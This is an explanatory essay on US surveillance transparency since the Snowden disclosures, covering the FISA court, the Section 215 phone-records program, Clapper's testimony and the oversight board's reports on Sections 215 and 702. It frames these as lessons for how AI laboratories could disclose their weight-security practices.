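# Transparency about classified US surveillance since Snowden, and its lessons for AI lab security

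## What was secret before 2013, and what did the Snowden disclosures change?

On 5 June 2013 the British newspaper *The Guardian* published a top-secret court order, the first of many documents leaked to the press by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The order required Verizon, a large US telephone company, to give the NSA its customers' call records on an "ongoing, daily basis", according to *NSA snooping on US phone calls*, a report from that week by the German broadcaster DW. Within days, further articles described a second program, which collected the content of emails and calls. The government then confirmed that both programs existed.

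Since then the United States has published three kinds of information about its secret surveillance. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, or the oversight board), a federal agency of up to five members, has access to classified programs and publishes reports on its investigations of them. The government releases redacted opinions of the court that supervises much of the surveillance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, has published yearly figures on their use of surveillance powers since 2014. Its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) is the thirteenth set.

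AI laboratories pose a similar problem. Outsiders need some assurance that thieves cannot copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run it), but a laboratory that described its defences in full would help the thieves. The record of the three surveillance measures is therefore relevant to what AI companies, and whoever inspects them, could usefully publish.

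### FISA and its court

Until 1978, presidents of both parties ordered national-security wiretaps on their own constitutional authority, without going to a judge. After abuses came to light, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required the government to get court approval for such wiretaps inside the United States. The act also created a special court to review these requests, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the surveillance court, or FISC).

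The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives the fullest public account of how the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court worked in 2013. The Chief Justice picked eleven sitting federal district judges, who took turns on duty in Washington for a week at a time. Justice Department lawyers submitted a draft application, normally seven days ahead. The court's legal staff looked for weaknesses in it and often telephoned the department with questions. The judge then signaled whether to expect approval, conditions or a refusal, and the government filed a final version or dropped the request. The judge sometimes held a hearing with the government's lawyer and a witness from the agency that wanted the surveillance, but nobody argued against the application at any stage.

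Judges also approve ordinary search warrants without hearing from the suspect, but the suspect usually finds out later. James Carr, a former judge of the surveillance court, told the Senate in 2013 that the subject of a normal search knows about it and can contest it, whereas the subject of a FISA order almost never can. As far as the board could establish, no criminal defendant had ever obtained the documents the government used to justify FISA surveillance to the court.

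The court's very high approval rate, which critics often cite, is weak evidence that it is a rubber stamp. Judges approve an even higher share of wiretap applications in ordinary criminal cases, and by the court's own count 24.4 per cent of the matters it received between July and September 2013 underwent substantive changes. A better criticism is that the court heard only the government on requests for whole programs. Former judges of the court told the board that they had been comfortable with this when the request concerned a single suspect, which is familiar work for a judge, but that opposing views would have helped them greatly with requests to set up new kinds of surveillance. The court began receiving such requests in 2004.

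### Phone records and foreign targets

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in 2001 after the September 11 attacks, widened a FISA provision on business records. It let the FBI seek surveillance court orders for "any tangible things" relevant to an authorized investigation. From May 2006, the court allowed a much broader use of Section 215, ordering certain telephone companies to give the NSA nearly all of their call records. It renewed these orders about every ninety days.

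If a woman in Ohio phoned a clinic across town in 2012, her telephone company logged the two numbers and the date, time and length of the call, as it would for her bill. A company under an order from the court sent that log to the NSA in its daily delivery, and the agency could keep it for five years. The log didn't include her name or anything she said, but a reverse directory would supply her name, and the clinic's number might well reveal the subject of the call. NSA analysts started their searches from a number with a suspected link to terrorism and could follow calls outward for three steps, so her record would come up if a chain of up to three calls connected her to such a number.

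Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, covers the content of communications. The targets must be foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad. If the same woman emailed a supplier in Istanbul whom the NSA had targeted, the US company that ran his email account had to turn over his messages in full, including hers. This is incidental collection, in which the government captures an American's words because the other party is a lawful foreign target. Once a year, the surveillance court reviews a certification that sets out the purposes and rules for Section 702 collection, but the agencies choose individual targets without a judge's approval.

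### What the public could read, and who knew more

US officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if they can identify or describe the damage its release could be expected to do to national security. For the most sensitive programs, people need both a clearance at the right level and individual approval based on what their work requires. Before releasing a secret document, agencies conduct a declassification review to decide which parts to publish and which to black out. Insiders have long complained that the system hides too much. The defence official Carol Haave told a House subcommittee in 2004 that as much as half of all defence secrets might be overclassified or need no classification.

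The statutes were never secret. Anyone could read Section 702 and learn roughly what it allowed, which was targeting foreigners abroad with the help of US companies. But reading Section 215 would not have given them a similar idea of the phone-records program. The statute provided for records to go to the FBI, but the NSA received them. It also required records to be relevant to an investigation, but the phone records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them.

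The government closed that gap with an argument in a secret memorandum to the surveillance court in May 2006. It argued that all the calls were relevant because terrorists' calls were hidden among billions of others, and analysts could find them only by searching the whole mass. Judge Malcolm Howard granted the request in a ten-page order, without an opinion explaining why the law allowed it. The court first set out its legal reasoning for the program on 29 August 2013, twelve weeks after *The Guardian*'s article.

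Before 2013, outsiders could only guess how the government was using Section 215. Some critics speculated in 2005 and 2006 that it might use the law to acquire entire data sets, though none imagined that it would receive new data every day. In 2011 Julian Sanchez, who followed the surveillance debates for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded from senators' hints that the secret use was probably location tracking. The NSA was in fact collecting other phone data under the program, but not location.

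Within the government, judges of the surveillance court had renewed the program every three months since 2006, and the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses of Congress had received the first order and the government's application. Other members of Congress could read neither document. Before Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the executive branch wrote a five-page paper for them, which they could read in a secure room. They could not copy it or take their notes out of the room. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not share the paper with the full House. The paper disclosed that the orders covered "substantially all" calls that the companies handled, including calls within the United States. It offered no legal analysis, and members' personal staff could not get the clearance needed to help with it.

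Defenders of the program later argued that Congress had endorsed the government's reading of Section 215 by extending the provision with this knowledge. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board rejected the argument because there had been no court opinion for Congress to endorse, most members had no access to the filings, and those who saw the paper had to interpret it without outside experts. Voters also could not hold anyone to account for the law because they had no way to find out what it meant in practice.

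### Secret law

A few senators had complained about that last point for years. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, knew about the program but could not describe it in public. In *Statement of Senator Wyden On Patriot Act Reauthorization* (2011), he warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He and three colleagues had just proposed that the Attorney General publish the official interpretation (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Amendment Requires Government to End Practice of Secretly Interpreting Law*, 2011). One of the sponsors described a significant gap between what the public thought the law said and what the government secretly claimed it said (Congressional Record, 2011). Congress extended the provision for four years, and the interpretation stayed secret.

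The senators accepted that intelligence agencies must hide whom they watch and how. *Secret Law*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, sums up their objection, which was that secret operations must still stay within a law that the public understands. The oversight board drew a similar line and worked out what it would have meant for Section 215. The government could have told Congress openly that it wanted to collect records in bulk, and published its criteria for choosing them and its rules for storing and searching them. It could still have withheld the names of the companies, and perhaps even the fact that the records were telephone records. The board worked this out in hindsight, and nobody can show that terrorists would have learned nothing from such disclosures. But the government had set a precedent in March 2012, when it published its rules for the National Counterterrorism Center's use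 of other agencies' databases, and the board saw no sign of harm from that.

Secrecy about the law mattered more than misconduct. The board found little misconduct, and it saw no evidence of bad faith among the officials who ran the phone-records program. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group with a long-running project on government secrecy, called the problem the "Snowden conundrum". All three branches of government had secretly approved the program, so an employee who used internal channels would have had no wrongdoing to report. On this view, the government considered the program lawful, but the program had gone beyond what the public had consented to, and only disclosure could reveal that.

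### James Clapper's testimony

The most damaging episode came on 12 March 2013, three months before the leak. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, was testifying to the Senate Intelligence Committee in what *James Clapper's testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014) describes as a rare open session. Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper replied "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly", adding that the agency might sometimes do so inadvertently. His answer was false, because the phone-records program was then in its seventh year under court orders.

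Clapper apologized in a letter that became public in early July. *DNI James Clapper's Letter Apologizing to Congress* (Wakeman, 2013) reproduced the main passage. Clapper called his response "clearly erroneous" and wrote that he had been thinking of the content of communications and of Section 702, under which the NSA picks up Americans' messages without targeting them, and had not thought of Section 215. His staff had admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, but he could not correct it publicly while the program was classified.

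Many people called Clapper's answer a lie to Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper “Lie,” and the Senate Intelligence Committee* argues that he can hardly have meant to deceive the committee, since every member already knew the truth. Its account is more troubling, because he misled members of the public who were paying attention and the committee let it happen. The committee could have announced, without revealing any secret, that the hearing record contained errors and should not be relied on, but it did not. Whatever Clapper intended, a statement the overseers knew to be false stood in the public record for twelve weeks, until a leak exposed it. Overseers with full access are evidently of little use to the public if they cannot, or will not, openly contradict an official.

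### The first official responses

The administration remained secretive at first. A senior official defended the collection of phone records to reporters, but anonymously and without confirming the document in *The Guardian*, as DW noted. Over the summer, Obama ordered the intelligence agencies to make public as much as they safely could about the programs. In August 2013 ODNI opened a website, IC on the Record (IC stands for "intelligence community"), which it describes as a "hub for further transparency". The site carried declassified court opinions, testimony and official statements, and had published more than 5,000 pages by October 2015, according to ODNI (2015). The surveillance court started its own website for orders and filings. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had been suing for documents since 2011, and the government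 now quickly released redacted versions.

These releases were less of a break with the past than their page counts suggest. The oversight board observed in January 2014 that nearly everything released so far concerned programs Snowden had already exposed. Any harm had already been done, and officials judged that a little more detail would add little to it. The releases therefore showed hardly anything about what the agencies would disclose about a program that nobody had leaked.

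Obama (2014) responded to Snowden's disclosures on 17 January 2014 in *President Obama Speaks on U.S. Intelligence Programs*. He said they had shown adversaries methods that the agencies relied on, but conceded that the phone-records program had never faced a vigorous public debate and that it was not enough for leaders to say "Trust us". By then the government had declassified more than 40 opinions and orders of the surveillance court. Obama told the Director of National Intelligence to review future opinions with broad privacy implications each year for possible publication, and Congress later made such reviews a legal duty. He asked Congress to create a panel of outside advocates who could argue before the court in significant cases, and promised to let companies publish more about the orders they received. He also cut the reach of phone-record searches from three steps to two, required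 a judge's finding before each search except in emergencies, and asked for a replacement program in which the government would not hold the records. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

Meanwhile, Clapper's office worked on a standing transparency policy, which he had ordered in June 2014 to "earn and retain public trust", in ODNI's words. The resulting Principles of Intelligence Transparency appeared in February 2015. The four principles are that agencies should help the public understand what they do and under which laws and controls, publish clearly and on their own initiative, continue to protect sources and methods, and organize their staff and procedures accordingly. Under the third principle, the Intelligence Community promises never to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and to weigh the public interest as far as feasible when deciding what to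 classify. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the promise to weigh the public interest went further than the president's own order on classification, but that the October 2015 plan for carrying out the Principles had no deadlines or specific commitments.

When Clapper presented that plan, he acknowledged that many Americans now doubted whether the agencies respected the law and people's privacy, Federal News Network reported. He said openness would also inform adversaries but was "worth the cost", because agencies would do their work less well if they lost the public's confidence. Busby and Slick (2018), in *Glasnost for US Intelligence*, find two assumptions in this reasoning: that people who understand the agencies better will be readier to see them as legitimate and their work as necessary, and that the trust gained will make up for the added effort and lost effectiveness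 that openness brings. Both assumptions are about how the public reacts, so regular polling would be the obvious way to check them. Busby and Slick add that the agencies could hardly do this themselves, because any attempt by an intelligence service to measure American opinion would stir memories of the Cold War, so outsiders did the polling.

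## What did the oversight board reveal about the bulk collection of phone records?

On 23 January 2014, six days after Obama's speech, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its report on the phone-records program. Three of its five members concluded that the program was illegal and should end. The board based much of its description of the program on court orders and sworn statements the government had already released. Its main contribution was to use the classified files to check the government's claim that the phone records had helped catch terrorists.

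### From classified files to a public report

The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks proposed a board of this kind in 2004. Two short-lived versions followed before Congress made it an independent agency in 2007, but it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012. Its chairman, David Medine, took office on 29 May 2013, a week before *The Guardian*'s article. The president appoints members to six-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party. In 2013 the four part-time members could work at most sixty days a year, and the board had two permanent employees.

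By law, the board can see any relevant record in the executive branch, including classified ones, and can interview officials. It needs the Attorney General's help to subpoena anyone outside the government. Its members and staff hold security clearances, and it must publish as much of its work as it can without revealing secrets. It can recommend changes but can't order them.

A week after the first leak, thirteen senators asked the board for an unclassified report. Five agencies gave the board classified briefings, and the NSA demonstrated the phone-records system. The board read secret court opinions and reports by inspectors general. It also questioned officials, former judges and outside experts at a public workshop in July and a hearing in November.

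The board then let the surveillance court's staff check the facts in its draft description of the court, and let the intelligence agencies do the same for parts of the draft on the program's effectiveness. It withheld its conclusions from both. A classification review followed, and the board reported that none of the resulting changes affected its analysis. The White House, however, saw the conclusions early. It had a near-final draft of the main sections by 3 January, and the board met Obama five days later.

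Rachel Brand, a board member who dissented, sent a draft of her statement to the NSA's general counsel, according to the national-security blog emptywheel, which examined their emails. The government withheld the draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's lawyer influenced her statement.

### How a search worked

The surveillance court let NSA analysts search the phone records only by starting from a "seed", usually a phone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to determine that there was a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the number was associated with a terrorist group named in the court's order. For example, it would be enough if one intelligence report showed a man emailing a known suspect to further a terrorist plot and another gave a phone number he was believed to use. The approval lasted a year, or six months if the number seemed to belong to a US person (broadly,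 a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a US company or association).

The software then followed calls outward from the seed for up to three steps, which analysts called hops. The board worked out the reach of a search by assuming that each number had 75 new contacts:

- One hop reaches 75 numbers.
- Two hops reach 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers.
- Three hops reach 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers.

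The NSA used just under 300 seeds in 2012. At 421,875 numbers each, 300 seeds would bring in records involving about 127 million phone numbers. The real figure would be lower if the seeds' networks overlapped, and nobody outside the NSA could check the assumption of 75 contacts per number. Still, the statistic the government preferred to cite, fewer than 300 seeds a year, was a poor guide to how many people the searches touched. On the same assumption, Obama's cut from three hops to two reduced the reach of each search by a factor of 75.

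The search results had weaker protection than the main database. From late 2012, the court let the NSA run all approved seeds automatically and keep the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search it for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even if they had no suspicion about the number they were searching for. The court's orders set no time limit on keeping these records and did not require the NSA to log the searches.

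### Twelve claimed successes

After the leaks, the intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which surveillance under Section 215 or Section 702 had "contributed to a success story". Twelve of them involved the phone records. For each of these, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board asked what the records had achieved and whether a targeted request to a phone company could have done the same.

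The board found no case in which the records had directly contributed to discovering or stopping a plot. In five cases, the records had helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection. In seven, they had added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, but the FBI nearly always obtained those details independently. Four cases were urgent enough for speed to matter, but the records did not help disrupt an attack in any of them. In one case, the records had arguably helped identify a new suspect. Some cases fit more than one description.

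Officials most often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had intercepted emails in which an unknown person in the United States asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi by using a national security letter, a written demand for records that does not require a judge's approval. Agents followed Zazi from Colorado to New York, where he learned they were watching him and abandoned the plan. In the phone records, the NSA found a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices, Adis Medunjanin. But the FBI already knew about Medunjanin and did not arrest him until the following January, so the speed of the NSA's search made no apparent difference.

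The government's strongest case, and the most contested of the twelve, was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his phone and a Somali number associated with the militant group Al Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old investigation of him, and in 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of sending the group money. The board thought that agents might well have found him anyway, because his number was already linked to other FBI investigations, but it conceded that conventional methods would have been slower or less likely to find the link. Moalin appealed, and in 2020 a federal appeals court in California upheld the convictions but ruled that the phone-records program had been illegal. The judges, who had read the classified record, also supported the board by finding that officials had given the public an inflated impression of the program's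 role in the case.

Officials also argued that the program could have prevented the September 11 attacks. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000, and the NSA had listened to the calls without knowing where he was. The board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked US phone companies for records of calls to it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa but had not told the FBI.

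The board described only four of the twelve cases in detail, and officials had already discussed all four in public. It summarised the other eight in a few sentences, so the public had to trust its account of them. The two dissenters had seen the same files and disputed how much the successes mattered, but neither named a case that the majority had described wrongly.

### The legal argument

Besides the NSA's role and the missing link to any particular investigation, the board's majority had three other objections to the government's use of Section 215. It argued that the word "relevant" in the statute would no longer limit anything if every American's calls were relevant because a few might prove useful. The provision also covered only records that a business already had, but these orders demanded records of future calls. Finally, a separate law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act,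 forbids phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which do not include Section 215 orders.

According to both dissenters, the whole board agreed that the phone records program was constitutional under existing Supreme Court rulings, chiefly *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which denied constitutional protection to the numbers a person dials. The majority added that a program of this size was unlike anything the courts had considered and that the law might change.

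The surveillance court had reached the opposite conclusion about the statute, and at least fifteen federal judges had approved the program by January 2014. Their approach went back to a 2004 opinion in which Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly allowed the NSA to collect internet metadata (data about messages, such as the sender and recipient) in bulk. She accepted the government's argument about relevance, which it reused for phone records two years later. She also deferred to senior officials' judgment that the method would work. The NSA later abandoned the internet program after concluding that it had limited value. The board's review of the twelve cases also raised doubts about the value of collecting phone records in bulk.

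Ordinary courts disagreed with each other too. The American Civil Liberties Union sued six days after the first leak, and in December 2013 a judge in New York ruled for the government. On 7 May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court reversed that decision, and all three judges held that Section 215 did not authorise the program. Like the board's majority, they found that the government had interpreted "relevant" so broadly that it covered everything, and that Congress had not approved this interpretation when it extended the law. They did not decide whether the program was constitutional, and they did not order an immediate halt because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was debating its replacement.

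The surveillance court did not have to follow that ruling. In June 2015 one of its judges, Michael Mosman, disagreed with the appeals court and let the collection continue for a transition period that Congress had allowed. The Supreme Court never settled the matter.

### The votes and the dissents

The board made twelve recommendations. The separate statements by Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, its two Republican members, show how the votes fell.

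| | Recommendation | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | End the bulk phone-records program | 3–2 |
| 2 | Meanwhile, keep records for three years instead of five, search two hops instead of three, send the NSA's findings of suspicion to the surveillance court after the searches, and require such findings for searches of the corporate store | 5–0 |
| 3 | Let the court hear outside advocates in novel and significant cases | 5–0 |
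| 4 | Expand appeals against the court's decisions | 5–0 |
| 5 | Make more use of technical experts and outside legal views in court | 5–0 |
| 6 | Release important new court opinions with minimal redactions | 5–0 |
| 7 | Review important older opinions for release | 5–0 |
| 8 | Report publicly on the outside advocates' work | 5–0 |
| 9 | Let companies publish figures on the orders they receive, and publish more detailed government statistics | 5–0 |
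| 10 | Keep the board fully informed about surveillance under FISA | 5–0 |
| 11 | Begin to develop principles for what to keep secret and what to release | 5–0 |
| 12 | Make public the scope of surveillance powers that affect Americans | 3–2 |

Brand considered the government's reading of Section 215 reasonable and thought the courts should decide whether it was right. She thought the board had little to add without briefs from opposing lawyers, and that telling officials they had broken the law for years would demoralise them. She also rejected the majority's use of past results to measure the program's value. She argued that the program was meant for the next large plot, when analysts might need to search several companies' old records within hours, and that those results could not show how useful it would be then. She would have ended it only once the government had an adequate alternative.

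The majority answered the insurance argument by pointing out that the program had given no warning of the attempted attacks on the New York subway, a Christmas Day flight and Times Square. This evidence is fair but not conclusive, since serious plots are rare and seven years is a short trial. The disagreement was partly about who should bear the burden of proof. Three members wanted strong evidence of results before the government kept nearly everyone's calling records. Brand thought the actual intrusion was small because people looked at only a tiny fraction of the records.

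Cook agreed that the government had not yet justified the program in its existing form, but she wanted to keep a modified version. She put more value than the majority did on ruling out false leads and confirming other intelligence. She also complained that the majority had used all of the permanent staff's time to draft the report, which left the dissenters unable to answer at similar length. Grassley (2014) raised this complaint with Medine in *Senator Grassley's Questions for the Record* after a Senate hearing. The minority's right to publish a reply was the only check on the board's majority, and having only two permanent employees weakened that check.

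### How far the report caused the reform

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215, and the NSA stopped collecting the records that November. Adam Klein, a later chairman of the board, told the Senate that the act had implemented many of the report's recommendations. The act did match many of them, but the board was one of several bodies pressing for similar changes.

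The oversight board would not have written its report without Snowden. Its members had access to secret programs from August 2012, but they chose Section 702 as their priority. The campaign against bulk collection was also well under way before they published. Members of Congress introduced the first version of the USA FREEDOM Act in October 2013. In December, a review group of five outside advisers, whom Obama had appointed and given access to secrets, found that the program was not essential to preventing attacks and recommended that the government stop storing the records. By mid-January, the U.S. Senate had the group's report and a paper on the program's effectiveness by Marshall Erwin of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University.

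The report also failed to get Congress to act quickly. Medine presented it to the House Judiciary Committee within two weeks (Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*), and the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing eight days later. Yet in November 2014 the Senate blocked the reform bill. The Senate passed a version of the bill seven months later, after the appeals court ruled the program illegal and Section 215 expired. The expiry date forced Congress to act, and the ruling made a simple renewal much harder to defend.

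The board probably had more influence on the details. Obama's cut from three hops to two matched a proposal the White House had received in draft two weeks before his speech. The report also gave reformers a case-by-case rebuttal of the claim that the program saved lives, written by people who had seen the evidence. But the review group had reached much the same conclusion a month earlier, so it is hard to argue that bulk collection would have survived without the board.

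### The replacement program

The board's majority wanted to end bulk collection without creating a new program, because it thought subpoenas, national security letters and other existing tools were enough. Congress ended bulk collection in the USA FREEDOM Act but also created a new call-records program. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, from the watchdog group POGO, describes the program as a concession to win the intelligence agencies' support. Under the program, phone companies kept their own records. Once the surveillance court had approved a specific number, the government could demand records of that number's calls and its contacts' calls, a range known as two hops.

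Under this design, if a company's data wrongly listed a stranger as a contact of the target, the NSA could request the stranger's calls as well. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the trade publication FCW that one bad record at the first hop could bring in "a huge number" at the second. In 2018 the government collected more than 434 million call records, including duplicates, from 11 targets, or about 39 million per target. That year the NSA announced that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. The agency could not separate these from the rest, so it began deleting everything it had collected under the program since 2015. It suspended the program in early 2019.

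The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the program in a February 2020 report, issued in classified and public versions. Until then, the public had known about the deletions but not what the program had cost or produced. It had cost $100 million and yielded two unique leads, according to a *New York Times* headline reproduced in the board's *Events and Press*. The FBI vetted a person because of one lead but took no further action, and the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation. These results fit the majority's view in 2014 that the government could manage without a special program, though they cannot prove that the earlier and much larger program was equally unproductive.

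This time the board had no part in the shutdown. *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* points out that the NSA had already suspended the program and decommissioned the equipment by the time the board finished its review. The remaining question was whether the agency should keep the power to restart it. The Trump administration wanted Congress to renew the authority permanently. Edward Felten, a computer scientist on the board, publicly urged Congress to let it end. The authority lapsed on 15 March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a wider package of surveillance laws.

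## Why did the board's three reports on Section 702 reach different conclusions?

The oversight board has published three reports on Section 702, the provision for collecting foreigners' communications through US companies. All five members adopted the first in July 2014. The board adopted the second by three votes to two in September 2023. Its staff wrote the third, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), when the board had only one member left and could not hold a vote.

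All three reports found the program valuable, and none called it illegal. They differ mainly over U.S. person queries, which are searches of already collected communications using a term linked to a U.S. person, such as an email address. In 2014 the board asked for clearer rules on these searches. In 2023 its majority wanted a court to approve them, and in 2026 its staff worried that FBI agents might be making too few searches. Both the FBI's behaviour and the board had changed between reports.

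| | July 2014 | September 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 5–0 | 3–2 | None |
| Legality | Core lawful, some features near the constitutional limit | No finding of illegality | Lawful, citing court rulings |
| Value | Revealed unknown plots | Country safer with the program | Country safer with the program |
| Targeting errors | 0.4% of NSA decisions picked a U.S. person or someone in the US | NSA compliance of at least 99.85% | NSA compliance of at least 99.82% |
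| FBI's U.S. person queries | Not counted | 119,383 in 2022 | 7,413 in 2025 |
| Main point about those queries | FBI needs clearer rules | A court should approve them | FBI may be missing threats |

### The unanimous report of 2014

In early 2014, most of what the public knew about Section 702 came from Snowden's documents and the government's responses to them. The board's July report was the first comprehensive unclassified account of how the program worked. The intelligence agencies declassified more than a hundred facts for the report at the board's request.

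The report explained two methods of collection. In the first, known as PRISM, the government gives a company such as an email provider a "selector", meaning an address or number that a target uses, and the company hands over the messages sent to and from it. In the second, called upstream collection, the telecommunications companies that run the internet's main cables pick out traffic that matches a selector. At the time, upstream collection also included messages that only mentioned a selector. The NSA could therefore receive an email between two people who were not targets if one of them had pasted a target's email address into it. The agency stopped this "abouts" collection in 2017, and Congress banned it in 2024.

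The board concluded that the statute clearly authorised the core of the program and that the core was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. But it thought three features brought the program close to the constitutional limit: "abouts" collection, U.S. person queries, and the incidental collection of an unknown but possibly large number of Americans' messages.

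The same five members had split over the collection of phone records six months earlier. They found Section 702 easier to agree on because Congress had clearly authorised it, analysts had to choose each target individually, and there was much better evidence that it worked. The board reviewed about thirty cases in which Section 702 had provided the first sign of an unknown terrorist or plot, but had found no case in which the phone records directly helped to discover one.

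The board relied on a Justice Department review of how often the NSA was wrong about whom it was targeting. In 0.4 per cent of targeting decisions, the selector turned out to belong to a U.S. person or someone inside the United States.

The report's figures on searches were incomplete. In 2013 the NSA had approved 198 U.S. person terms for searching the content of messages, and the CIA had run about 1,900 such searches. The FBI, which searched far more often, kept no count. The board asked the FBI to describe its actual practice in its written rules and to accept some limits on using the material in ordinary criminal cases. Medine and Patricia Wald, a former federal appeals judge, went further and thought the surveillance court should approve the search terms. So in 2014 two of the five members already supported the idea that later divided the board.

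### What the FBI had done by 2023

When FBI agents looked up a name, their system searched several databases at once. Until the summer of 2021, these included Section 702 material unless the agent opted out, so many agents searched it without meaning to. The rules required each search of Section 702 material to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or, at the FBI, evidence of a crime.

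Agents could also search for many terms at once in a "batch job" with a single justification. The 2026 PCLOB report gives the example of an analyst who searches for fifty numbers found in a terrorist's phone. If two of the numbers fail the test, reviewers count all fifty searches as improper. Batch jobs produced tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021.

Some of the misuse involved politics. The FBI admitted improperly searching for people involved in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*. In 2014 the board had unanimously described the program as a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because the government could not target Americans or monitor all of their communications. That reasoning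 was sound for collection, but less reassuring about how officials might later search the collected data.

A safeguard that Congress added in 2018 had also failed. It required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain U.S. person queries in ordinary criminal investigations. By September 2023 the FBI had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases that required one.

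### The split over court approval

None of the members who voted in 2023 had served in 2014. The majority was three Democrats: Sharon Bradford Franklin, the chair; Edward Felten, the computer scientist who had argued against keeping the phone-records power; and Travis LeBlanc, a lawyer. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, refused to join the report and wrote their own statement. Both groups agreed that Section 702 made the country safer and that Congress should renew it.

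The report updated the public account of the program after nine years. It described the FBI's failures at length and gave examples of misuse elsewhere, including an NSA analyst's searches for two people the analyst had met through an online dating service.

The majority wanted the surveillance court to approve each U.S. person query before officials could read the results, except in emergencies or when the person consented. This was only partly a warrant requirement, though commentators often call it one. A warrant normally requires probable cause, which the majority would have demanded only when officials were looking at least partly for evidence of a crime. For other searches, the main change was that a judge, rather than officials, would have applied the existing test of whether the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

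The government may collect an American's emails to a foreign target without a warrant because it is watching the foreigner. The majority argued that once an agent searches for the American by name, the American becomes the subject of interest. In most other settings, a judge would have to approve reading that person's private messages. Years of internal rules had not stopped the FBI from making large numbers of improper searches, so the majority wanted a check from outside the executive branch.

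Williams and DiZinno replied that a search collects nothing new and that the government already holds the messages lawfully. They also argued that agents need these searches most at the start of an inquiry, when they may have little more than a tip to show a judge. A search can reveal that a tip is wrong, or that foreign hackers have broken into an American company's accounts. The majority had recognised the value of searches that help warn victims. Its exception for consent would have covered some of these searches, but officials cannot easily ask for consent before they know who the victims are. The two Republicans preferred to strengthen the FBI's internal approvals, audits and penalties, some of which the bureau had already introduced.

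Court rulings partly support each side. Three federal appeals courts have held that incidental collection under Section 702 does not require a warrant. One of them heard the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man convicted of supporting terrorism. It treated later searches of the collected messages as a separate question and sent that question back to the trial court. In a ruling unsealed in January 2025, the trial judge found that the FBI should have had a warrant to search for his messages, though she did not exclude the evidence. So even if the government holds messages lawfully, it may still need a warrant to search them.

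The practical objection to requiring court approval depends heavily on the number of searches. If the FBI had needed approval for every term it searched in 2022, the surveillance court's eleven judges would have faced about 480 requests between them each working day. At the 2025 level, they would have faced about 30, before any exceptions. That is still a lot of work, but the objection is much weaker than it was when the board voted.

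Congress sided with the dissenters. In April 2024, an amendment to require warrants failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) then renewed Section 702 for two years and tightened the FBI's internal controls. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve each U.S. person query in advance, except in emergencies, and the Justice Department must audit every query afterwards. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists.

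### The staff report of 2026

The board still had a quorum when it authorised the third project in December 2024, a month before it lost its Democratic members. Six agencies and departments briefed the staff and gave them classified material. The staff published their report on 2 April 2026, eighteen days before Section 702 was due to expire, and gave a longer classified version to the White House, the agencies and Congress. The public version covers only what had changed since 2023. Its account of the surveillance court's approvals stops at the 2025 procedures. Rijo (2026) reported in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that the court's 2026 ruling was still secret in late November.

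According to a footnote on the first page of the summary, the report contains the staff's analysis, and no quorum of the board had voted on it or approved it. Williams, one of the two members who dissented in 2023, was the only member in office. The report's conclusions are close to those of her dissent, and it cites the dissenters' statement for several points, including the earlier compliance rates.

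**Value.** The report's best-known figure is the share of articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's daily intelligence summary, that contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA. It was 63 per cent in 2025, up from 59 per cent in 2024. Section 702 also contributed to 24 per cent of the NSA's own intelligence reports in both years.

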